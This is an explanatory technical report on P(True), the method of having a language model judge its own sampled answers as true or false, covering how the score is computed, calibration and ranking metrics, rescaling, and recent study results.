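# Self-evaluation probabilities: can a language model tell which of its own sampled answers are correct?

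## Asking a model whether its own answer is correct

A language model can answer a question and then, in a fresh prompt, judge its own answer. If the judgment is a choice between "True" and "False", the probability the model assigns to "True" can serve as a confidence score for that answer. Researchers call this score P(True). Developers can use it to withhold doubtful answers, to choose one answer out of several, or to decide which answers a person should check. Computing the score requires an extra pass through the model but no further training.

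Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested it on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, missing words in stories and short Python programs. Their long-term interest was honesty. An honest system has to report how confident it is, which requires recognizing what it does and does not know.

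"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" began with multiple-choice questions, where large models gave the lettered options probabilities that matched how often each option was right. Picking the best of four options is a relative judgment, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model could judge one answer on its own. They first replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), chose the new option too rarely. They then dropped the list and asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. That worked on answers written by people, and they next tested answers the model had written itself.

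"True" here means true by the accepted standard. Kadavath and colleagues point out that they cannot separate the truth from what people say when a model is trained to imitate human writing. They also note that their experiments do not address models that have learned to deceive.

### From question to score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it assigns each token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

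p(token) = exp(logit / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

Software writes an answer by drawing one token from these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. When the temperature T is 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1 have probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. An answer drawn this way is called a sample, and a second sample for the same question may well differ.

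Take the question of who wrote *Frankenstein*. The right answer is Mary Shelley, but suppose the draw happens to produce "Percy Shelley", her husband. The software now puts this sample into a new prompt, in the format that Kadavath and colleagues used:

```
Question: Who wrote the novel Frankenstein?
Proposed Answer: Percy Shelley
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
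```

The model does not have to write anything at this point. The software runs it over the prompt once and looks up the probabilities for the next token. Say that A gets 0.18 and B gets 0.42, while the other 0.40 is scattered over tokens that are neither. The usual score keeps only the two verdicts and rescales them:

P(True) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30

The model already gave "Percy Shelley" a probability while writing it, but that probability depends on the wording as well as the answer. "Mary Shelley", "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" and "It was Mary Shelley" split the probability of a single answer, so each looks less likely than it should. Asking for a verdict by letter avoids this problem because the verdict has no paraphrases. Kadavath and colleagues considered it essential for this reason to show the model the options, and they expected calibration to be easier when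 each option is a single token.

Most of the experiments added solved examples before the prompt shown above. These were either a fixed set of six, which was the first set tried and was never tuned, or twenty drawn from the same test. The examples mostly improve the calibration of the model's probabilities. In another version, the model also sees several of its other sampled answers before it judges one.

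### Reading the verdict

Researchers compute the score in different ways, which can change the result. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) takes the probability of A from the twenty most likely tokens and does not normalize it, which would give 0.18 for Percy Shelley instead of 0.30. An unnormalized score can be low because the model favors "False" or because it is likely to start its reply with some other word. Normalizing removes the second cause, but if A and B together hold only 2% of the probability, the score depends on the ratio between two tokens that the model would hardly ever write.

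Many implementations drop the letters and ask for the word "True" or "False". The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, often has separate tokens for "True", "true" and "TRUE", and for each of these with a space in front, so the probability of one verdict is split across several tokens. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of the common variants on each side and compares the two totals. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, instead compare the most probable variant of "True" with the most probable variant of "False".

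These two rules can give different verdicts. Suppose "True" has probability 0.30 without a leading space and 0.20 with one, while "False" has 0.35 and 0.01. Adding both variants of each word gives "True" a normalized probability of 0.50 / 0.86 = 0.58, while using only the more probable variant of each gives 0.30 / 0.65 = 0.46.

Words that span several tokens make worse targets, because a first-token probability covers only the beginning of the word. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which reads true/false verdicts on plain statements, discards any spelling that the tokenizer splits. Yeom and colleagues had the same problem in French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, where at least eight of their ten tokenizers split one or both words of the translated pair. They therefore translated the instructions but kept the English words "True" and "False" as the targets.

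Then there are models that do not reply with a bare verdict. Some open with formatting marks or a full sentence, and reasoning models open with a marker that begins their working. The first token then holds little information about the answer. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, a study of models that take both images and text, tested several ways round this:

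- Match keywords such as "correct" or "wrong" in the written reply. This always works, but it yields only a 1 or a 0.
- Search backwards from the end of the reply for the last "true" or "false", and read the probability at that position.
- Average the normalized score over every position where either word is among the twenty likeliest tokens.

If only one of the two words is among the twenty, they use the probability of "True", or one minus the probability of "False". A score found by searching backwards differs somewhat from the original P(True) because it depends on everything the model wrote before the verdict, including any reasoning. Phalod and Yeom and colleagues avoid this by reading the first token without letting the model write. However, Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that first-token probabilities do not always match what a model would go on to say.

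### Other ways to measure confidence

Several other scores are called confidence, and papers often compare them with P(True). Here are invented values of these scores for the sample "Percy Shelley".

| Signal | How to obtain it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges this answer | 0.30 |
| Sequence probability | Product of the token probabilities during writing: 0.05 × 0.80 | 0.04 |
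| Verbal confidence | The model writes "90%" | 0.90 |
| Agreement among samples | Share of ten further samples that give the same answer | 0.00 |
| P(IK) | Trained estimate, made before any answer exists | 0.90 |

Sequence probability takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates it while generating the answer. It measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording. Long answers get low probabilities even when they are correct, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token. For a two-token answer with probability 0.04, this is the square root of 0.04, or 0.20. A correct answer with unusual phrasing can still get a low score.

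Verbal confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes out, so it is available even when a company does not reveal token probabilities. The result depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass when wrong answers cost points. The rankings from these three formats barely correlated (0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, and in more than a quarter of those cases the model passed when it had the option.

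The label "P(True)" does not always refer to a token probability. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a number that the model reports in a second call, after its answer is fixed. Under this report's definitions, that number is verbal confidence.

Judging an answer by whether other samples agree with it assumes that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it makes up. This fails when the model repeats a misconception. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each of 99 trivia questions. All three matched the original for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. The method can also fail when correct answers vary. On programming problems, Kadavath and colleagues found that the entropy of the samples, a measure of how widely they spread, was a worse guide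 to correctness for larger models, which often wrote several different correct programs.

P(IK), short for "I know", is a model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly, made without considering any particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output to the model and trained the whole model to predict this. They sampled 30 answers to each training question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The estimate also depends on what else is in the prompt. When the 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Adding the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%.

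The 0.90 for P(IK) and the 0.30 for P(True) in the table are compatible because the model usually gets this question right, but "Percy Shelley" is one of its wrong answers. The verbal 90%, however, is the model's stated confidence in this particular answer, and it is far too high.

Researchers have not settled which signal works best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three of them for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31), followed by verbal confidence (0.21) and P(True) (0.19). But verbal confidence worked best for deciding which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, none of these differences is reliable.

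### Measuring whether a score is any good

A score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. With perfect calibration, 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever the scale of the numbers. We can compute the usual measures by hand from six invented answers, each to a different question.

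| Answer | P(True) | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.7 | No (0) | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Yes (1) | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.3 | No (0) | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.1 | No (0) | 0.01 |

To compute the **expected calibration error (ECE)**, we sort the answers into bins by score. We then take the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A perfect ECE is zero. For example, suppose there are three bins of two answers each. The top bin has an average score of 0.85 and 100% of its answers are correct, so its gap is 0.15. The middle bin has an average score of 0.65 and 50% correct, which is also a gap of 0.15. The bottom bin has an average score of 0.20 and 0% correct, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.20) / 3 ≈ 0.17.

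The calibration error depends on the choice of bins. If we split the same six answers at 0.5, the upper four have an average probability of 0.75 and three are correct, so the gap is zero. The lower two have a gap of 0.20, which makes the overall error 0.07. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Yeom and colleagues use fifteen bins of equal width, so calibration errors from different papers are only roughly comparable.

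The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The last column sums to 0.80, so the Brier score here is 0.80 / 6 = 0.13. Lower is better, and a constant model score of 0.5 always gives a Brier score of 0.25. The Brier score is computed without bins and reflects both calibration and discrimination.

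**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. There are 3 × 3 = 9 such pairs here. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except one, where answer 4 (correct, 0.6) scores below answer 3 (incorrect, 0.7). AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

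Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.89, but the three-bin calibration error rises from 0.17 to 0.28 and the Brier score from 0.13 to 0.22. If all six answers instead get a score of 0.5, calibration is perfect because half of them are correct, but AUROC drops to 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

Ghosh and colleagues found something close to that second case in real data. On 842 questions, verbal confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070), mainly because it stayed near the average success rate. They showed this by splitting the Brier score into three parts: reliability, which is a calibration error; resolution, which measures how far the confidence score sorts answers into groups with different success rates; and uncertainty, which depends only on how often the answers are correct. Agreement had twice the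 resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

P(True) can also rank answers better than another score while being less well calibrated. Phalod compared it with a score based on length-normalized sequence probability, using Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. P(True) ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.59, but its calibration error was almost three times as high, at 0.35 against 0.12.

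For abstention, where a system withholds its low-scoring answers, the ranking of answers by score matters most. In the table, a system that gives only its two top-scoring answers makes no errors. With four answers the error rate is 1/4, and with all six it is 1/2. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower values are better.

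Each of the six answers belongs to a different question, so the 0.89 is a pooled AUROC, which compares answers across questions. A score can get a high pooled AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones. P(IK) is the extreme case, because it can do this while giving "Mary Shelley" and "Percy Shelley" the same value.

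## Whether the stated probability can be taken at face value

A developer who publishes only answers with a P(True) of at least 0.9 can expect no more than one in ten to be wrong, provided the score is calibrated. A calibration curve can show whether it is. The curve uses the same kind of bins as the expected calibration error and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average score. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, as when a bin has an average score of 0.9 but only 60% of its answers are correct, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The expected calibration error averages the distances from the diagonal, so it does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

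### Base models and worked examples

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues drew such curves for base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Each model judged its own answers on the study's five tasks.

The researchers expected a model to find its own answers harder to judge than answers written by people. A model samples answers to which it assigns high probability, so it tends to accept its own mistakes when it judges them. On human-written answers, the largest model had been well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. On its own answers, it was poorly calibrated at first. It gave typical answers probabilities close to 0.5, and in arithmetic it gave almost every answer, right or wrong, a probability above 0.5. Correct answers still tended to receive visibly higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

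Calibration became good when the prompt included twenty worked examples from the same test. AUROC improved much less.

The paper calls the first condition "zero-shot", which normally means a prompt without examples, but that prompt contained the six fixed examples. Three of these had the verdict "True" and three "False", whatever the test. Twenty examples from one test can also show the model roughly how often answers to that test are correct, which may explain part of the improvement, though the experiment did not isolate this effect. On programming and school mathematics, however, the answers that scored above 0.5 were more often correct with the fixed prompt than with twenty examples, possibly because answers to these tasks are long.

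A developer who wants the calibrated version therefore needs some questions of the same kind with known answers. Calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The same researchers saw this with P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model will answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on new trivia questions, but it gave low estimates for nearly all the missing-word puzzles and had a Brier score of 0.43 on them. Adding three more tasks to the training, including those puzzles, lowered that score to 0.11. On school mathematics, which was in neither training set, the trivia-trained model was mostly underconfident and the more broadly trained model was overconfident.

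### When a low error means little

A weak model can get an excellent Brier score without being able to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Suppose a model answers 2% of programming problems correctly and gives every answer a P(True) of 0. Its squared error is 1 for the 2% and 0 for the rest, so its Brier score is 0.02. A second model is right half the time. It gives 0.8 to half of its answers, of which 80% are correct, and 0.2 to the other half, of which 20% are correct. This model is perfectly calibrated and its scores are informative, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.16.

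Kadavath and colleagues warn that some of their small models look well calibrated only because their predictions are trivial. On arithmetic, school mathematics and programming, the small models were almost always wrong, so they could get good Brier scores by giving every answer a probability near zero. As a result, Brier scores did not improve with model size as one might expect.

One remedy is to compare the model's Brier score with that of a constant prediction. If a share *a* of the answers is correct, giving every answer the probability *a* yields a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). For the first model above, this baseline is 0.0196, slightly better than the model's own 0.02. For the second, the baseline is 0.25, and the model's Brier score is 36% lower.

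Comparing Brier scores with those of a constant prediction can change which published result looks better. Phalod tested a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, on TruthfulQA, where it answered 26.5% of the questions correctly. Its confidence score, based on length-normalized sequence probability, had a Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the 0.195 from predicting 26.5% for every answer. Another small model, Phi-2, answered 53.4% of the school science questions in ARC-Challenge correctly. Its P(True) had a higher, seemingly worse Brier score of 0.204, but this was 18% lower than the 0.249 from predicting 53.4% for every answer.

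### Rescaling the scores

When a model is badly calibrated but ranks its answers well, a simple formula can often correct the numbers. The most common correction is temperature scaling, which uses the same T as in sampling. For a choice between "True" and "False", it divides the log-odds of the score by T:

```
log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )
new p    = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds / T))
```

A temperature above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5. With T = 2.5, four scores change as follows.

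| Original P(True) | After rescaling |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 |

Rescaling has not changed the order of the scores. If these are four answers to one question, the first still has the highest score, so a system that picks the top answer makes the same choice. AUROC also stays the same. Calibration error can therefore go from poor to good while the system still picks the same wrong answers. Rescaling does affect a system with a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, the second answer passes before rescaling and fails afterwards.

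Temperature scaling also leaves each score on the same side of 0.5. If a model gives nearly all its answers scores above 0.5 but only 30% of them are correct, no temperature can make it well calibrated. Correcting its tendency to judge too many answers correct also requires shifting the log-odds. Platt scaling, another standard method, fits both a multiplier and a shift to answers whose correctness is known. It too preserves the order of the scores as long as the multiplier is positive.

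With more than two options, rescaling can slightly change the order of questions ranked by their highest probability, because the rescaled value depends on how the remaining probability was divided among the other options. When Phalod fitted a temperature to the sequence-probability score for multiple-choice answers, the AUROC of Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA fell from 0.593 to 0.576.

### After post-training

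Companies usually train a base model further before releasing it. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. This can concentrate the model's probability on a few options. Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick test on an RLHF-trained model, using the probabilities of multiple-choice options rather than P(True). The model looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests. Since the same temperature worked on all three, RLHF seems mainly to have made the probabilities too extreme. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

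Recent results for P(True) are mostly discouraging. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested it on twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models with downloadable weights, released in 2024 or 2025. The models wrote 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions. For multiple-choice questions, each prompt presented one option and the model reasoned about whether it was correct. A follow-up prompt then asked whether the model's response was true or false. For many models, the scores were close to 1 and seldom fell in the middle of the range. The calibration plots showed no meaningful relation between the score and the share of correct answers.

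Müller and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning. In a separate experiment, base and post-trained models chose among the letters A to D. Many of the instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated their probability on one letter, while Qwen3 and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept it spread out and remained better calibrated. That difference concerns the answer letters, so it does not show that P(True) works for Qwen3 or the distilled models. The researchers could not test which part of the training was responsible, because the developers do not disclose enough about it.

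Müller and colleagues distinguish overconfidence, where scores are too high, from polarization, where they collapse to the ends of the scale. They argue that recalibration cannot restore information that a polarized score has lost. This is true if the scores no longer rank correct answers above wrong ones, but scores can cluster near 1 and still preserve that ranking. Scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 look identical on a plot, yet a temperature of 5 turns them into 0.80 and 0.86. If correct answers tend to get the higher of the two, the score is still useful. AUROC would measure this, but the study did not use it to judge the methods. Its summary measure, the correlation between bin score and bin accuracy, also weights every occupied bin equally, so a bin with a handful of answers counts as much as one with thousands.

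On ARC-Challenge, as on TruthfulQA, Phalod found that Qwen-7B's P(True) was more useful for ranking answers than as a probability. Its AUROC was 0.89, the highest of five small models, but its calibration error was 0.24. These are the calibration errors of P(True) for all five models, with each model's accuracy.

| Model | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | ARC-Challenge: error | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: error |
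|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.59 |

TinyLlama's calibration error of 0.59 on TruthfulQA must come mostly from overconfidence, since only 27% of its answers were correct. Phi-2 is the only base model of the five and has by far the lowest errors. That fits the idea that post-training damages calibration, but Phi-2 also differs from the others in its training data and developer. Changing the opening sentence of the verification prompt mattered less, shifting the calibration errors by at most 0.06.

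These figures come from a narrow setting. The software scored each listed option by its likelihood and took the highest-scoring one as the model's answer, rather than having the model write its own. It also read the verdict from the first token, so the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, could not reason before judging.

### Questions with several correct answers

In the benchmark by Müller and colleagues, agreement among ten samples was well calibrated, but P(True) was not. However, each question in that benchmark had only one correct answer. When a question has several, samples can disagree and all be right.

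When a question has several correct answers, agreement between samples can understate how likely each one is to be correct. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with painkillers in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. Suppose a model is asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and 18 of its 20 samples correctly say acetaminophen. Agreement is 18/20 = 0.9, which matches the accuracy. If the model is instead asked which over-the-counter drug to take for a headache, 18 samples may again be correct, but with 6 saying acetaminophen and 12 saying ibuprofen. The agreement score for acetaminophen is then only 6/20 = 0.3, although it is also a correct answer.

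P(True) should not have this problem, because judging one answer does not require choosing it over the others. Kadavath and colleagues mention a relevant example from the researcher Owain Evans in connection with P(IK). If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, its probability of answering correctly is about 0.75. But a good judge should give the answer 51 (3 × 17) a P(True) near 1 and the answer 53, which is prime, a P(True) near 0.

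Wang and colleagues tested this with 12,000 questions that have one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions cover awards, political offices, regions, rivers, languages and types of number. Questions on the same subject share a template, such as "Name one person who received" a given award between two given years, so a wider range of years allows more correct answers without otherwise changing the wording. They measured accuracy and P(True) on each model's most likely answer instead of a random sample, and measured agreement across 20 samples at temperature 1. They used GPT-4o to check the answers against complete lists of correct ones.

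The results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, averaged over the six subjects, were as follows.

| Correct answers available | Accuracy | Average agreement | Average P(True) | P(True) minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 79.2% | 31.2 points |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 79.0% | 23.6 points |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 76.8% | 16.9 points |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 75.4% | 13.7 points |

Agreement is close to accuracy when a question has one correct answer, but almost 26 points too low when it has six. P(True) is too high throughout and falls by less than four points between one correct answer and six. Its calibration error is at least as large as the gap in the last column, so the error is at least 0.31 on questions with one correct answer.

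The model is overconfident on all four groups of questions, but the gap between P(True) and accuracy narrows as the number of correct answers grows. It narrows because more answers count as correct, not because the model judges its answers better. Accuracy rises by almost 14 points, and a calibrated score would have risen with it, but P(True) falls slightly.

Agreement fell more steeply for larger models. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by under 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model has learned more of the correct answers, so its samples are spread across more of them. If so, agreement will underestimate accuracy on questions with several correct answers by a wider margin as models learn more.

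The paper uses "calibration performance" to mean AUROC, so its ranking of methods does not show which ones give accurate probabilities. On the full mixture of questions, agreement ranked the Llama model's answers better than P(True) did (0.75 against 0.67), even though it was far too low on many of them. The paper's own method had a slightly higher AUROC, at 0.77. It adds up the sequence probabilities of all 20 samples, so different correct answers contribute to one total instead of lowering each other's scores. That total can exceed 1, so it would need rescaling to be read as a probability.

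## Showing the model several of its own samples first

Agreement among samples and P(True) draw on different information, and one prompt can combine them. The software samples several answers to a question, lists them in the prompt, and asks the model whether a particular one is correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that this improved base models' judgments of short answers. Later results with post-trained models are more mixed.

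### The list of brainstormed ideas

The paper's example question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists five answers sampled from the model at temperature 1 as "brainstormed ideas", including repeats: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. It then gives James Monroe as a possible answer for the model to judge, with the same two options as before. Since Monroe is one of the five, this leaves four other samples to compare it with.

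With the fixed set of six worked examples, adding comparison samples clearly improved the scores for trivia, arithmetic and missing words. It helped less with Python programs and written solutions to mathematics problems. Combining comparison samples with twenty worked examples from the same test gave the lowest Brier score on every task.

### Why the list might help

The list might help because it shows which answers recur. If the most common sample is usually right, a model could improve its verdicts just by counting. The list might instead let the model compare alternatives, a kind of relative judgment that the models had made well in the multiple-choice tests. Or the list might remind the model of the right answer. A model that sampled "Monroe" may give it a lower score after seeing "Jefferson" in the list.

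The fixed prompt makes it easy for a model to learn to judge an answer by counting how often it appears among the samples. The answer appears three times among the five samples in each of the three worked examples with the verdict "True", and once in each of the three with the verdict "False". A model could reproduce all six verdicts by counting, without knowing anything about presidents or arithmetic.

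The smaller gains on long answers are also consistent with the model counting matching samples, since two programs or written solutions rarely match word for word. But five programs are also harder to compare than five names, which could explain the smaller gains without counting.

A question whose most common answer is wrong would be more informative. Suppose a model's samples for the capital of Australia are Sydney, Sydney, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. Canberra is right but appears only once. Suppose also that the model slightly favors Canberra when it compares it directly with Sydney. The three explanations then predict different changes in P(True), and a different control would test each one.

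| How the list works | Score for Sydney | Score for Canberra | Change that should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Rises | Falls | List each answer only once |
| Comparison | Falls | Rises | Give the counts but hide the rival answers |
| Reminder | Falls | Barely changes | Leave Canberra out when the model judges Sydney |

Kadavath and colleagues did not run these controls, but two later studies of post-trained models offer partial evidence.

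Wang and colleagues, who tested questions with one or more correct answers, also tried a version of P(True) that shows the model several candidate answers. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on questions with a single correct answer, this raised AUROC from 0.729 to 0.760. The model may have been using the candidates to count how often the answers agreed, but measuring agreement among the samples directly, without asking the model for a verdict, gave a higher AUROC of 0.802.

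Showing the candidates also made the model more overconfident, raising its average P(True) on these questions from 79% to 88%. This could have happened because the candidates often repeated the answer being judged, or because the model treats any mention of an answer as support for it. If the main effect had been to show the model better answers, the average should have fallen.

The higher AUROC also depended on reading the score from the token probabilities. When Wang and colleagues estimated the score by sampling verdicts instead, showing the candidates lowered AUROC from 0.681 to 0.626. This is probably because the scores crowd together near 1, so a handful of sampled verdicts will usually all be "True" for every answer.

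In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) come closer to testing the counting explanation, because they removed duplicates from the list. They tested five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral to GPT-4.1, on TruthfulQA, MMLU (academic questions) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exam questions). Each model judged up to four of its samples, with and without the others in view. Showing the others raised AUROC in seven of the fifteen combinations of model and test and lowered it in eight, and the average change was close to zero.

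One would expect this result if the benefit came from counting. However, the software discarded only exact duplicates, so several wordings of the same answer could remain. The model's highest-scoring answer also had to be chosen again in each condition, so the two AUROCs cover partly different answers.

### Judging, choosing and scoring separately

The model can judge one answer with the others in view, choose among lettered answers, or judge each answer in a separate prompt, after which software compares the judgments.

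When a model chooses among lettered answers, the letters' probabilities add up to one, so a wrong answer can score highly just because the others are worse. If the model instead judges each answer separately, it can give all of them 0.05 or all of them 0.95.

*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced several methods of this kind, meant to replace sequence probability with scores read from a single token. In the version that Kapikiran and colleagues retested, the model first samples four answers at temperature 1.

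- **Sample and Select** lists the answers as A to D and asks for the best one. The software takes the letter with the highest probability, and the logarithm of that probability is the confidence score.
- **Sample and Eval** asks about each answer in its own prompt, with the options "Yes" and "No". The software takes the answer with the highest probability of "Yes", which also serves as the confidence score.
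- **Hybrid** chooses an answer by letter, as in Sample and Select, but takes its confidence score from the yes/no question.
- **"None of the above"** adds an option E to the lettered list. The software never selects E, but uses its probability as a sign that all the answers may be bad.

```
Sample and Select:   score = log of the highest p(letter), A to D
Sample and Eval:     score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))
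Hybrid:              score = the same, for the answer chosen by letter

p(none)            = p(E) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D) + p(E))
Select with none:    score = −p(none)
Hybrid with none:    score = Hybrid score − p(none)
```

Kapikiran and colleagues illustrate the methods with a question about which US state produces the most peaches. GPT-4.1 gave the reference answer, California, in three of its four samples, worded differently each time, and Georgia in the other. When the model chose by letter, the first California answer had a probability of about 0.90, and "none of the above" had about 0.001. In separate yes/no judgments, the California answers scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, and Georgia scored 0.42. The Hybrid score was therefore 0.99, and subtracting the probability of "none of the above" barely changed it.

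The example also shows a weakness of Sample and Select. Three of the lettered options gave the same answer in different words, and a model with no preference among the wordings could have given each about a third of the probability. Its confidence score would then have been low even though nearly all the probability was on California. True/false verdicts avoid this paraphrase problem.

The yes/no question also differs from the original P(True) prompt. It asks whether the answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a true but unhelpful answer may get a low score.

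The table below gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the five models. The first row is for a single answer, which the model wrote at temperature 0.

| Method | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) for a single answer | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Sample and Select | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Sample and Select with "none of the above" | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Sample and Eval | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
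| Sample and Eval with the other answers in view | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Hybrid | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

These are pooled AUROCs, with one chosen answer per question, so they measure how useful a score is for deciding when to abstain. Individual results vary widely. The last method ranges from 0.56 to 0.74, and larger models did not do consistently better.

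Sample and Select chose comparatively accurate answers, but its confidence scores were little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probability of an answer's letter measures how that answer compares with the others, so the best of four answers may score highly and still be wrong.

Adding "none of the above" raised AUROC in 26 of 30 comparisons. The 2022 models were biased against this option, but that matters less here because it cannot be chosen as the final answer. Its probability may be too low on every question and still be higher on the questions where all the answers are bad.

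The extra samples helped little when the model judged them one at a time. In the table, Sample and Eval roughly matches P(True) for a single answer, but GPT-OSS-120B lowers the single-answer average, with an AUROC of about 0.50 on all three tests. Without that model, P(True) for a single answer averages 0.68, 0.66 and 0.66, slightly ahead of Sample and Eval on each test.

### A tendency to affirm

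Another problem with separate judgments is that a model may accept incompatible answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that lacks information about when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born. It might assign 60% to 1980 and 60% to 1990. At most one can be right, so the two probabilities should not add up to more than 100%.

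When a model knows little about a subject, a claim in the prompt can raise its confidence in that claim simply by being there. This tendency has been called suggestibility. It is not necessarily irrational, since the fact that somebody proposed an answer may be weak evidence for it. But when a model judges its own samples, the answer came from the model itself, so its presence in the prompt adds no outside evidence.

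To test for suggestibility, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had the model Qwen3-8B generate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and judge each candidate separately. They then added up the ten P(True) scores, correcting for candidates that overlapped in meaning. If the scores reflected gaps in the model's knowledge, the total should be near 1 for questions it answered correctly and near 0 for the rest. If the model tended to give high scores to unfamiliar claims, the total should be higher for the questions it got wrong.

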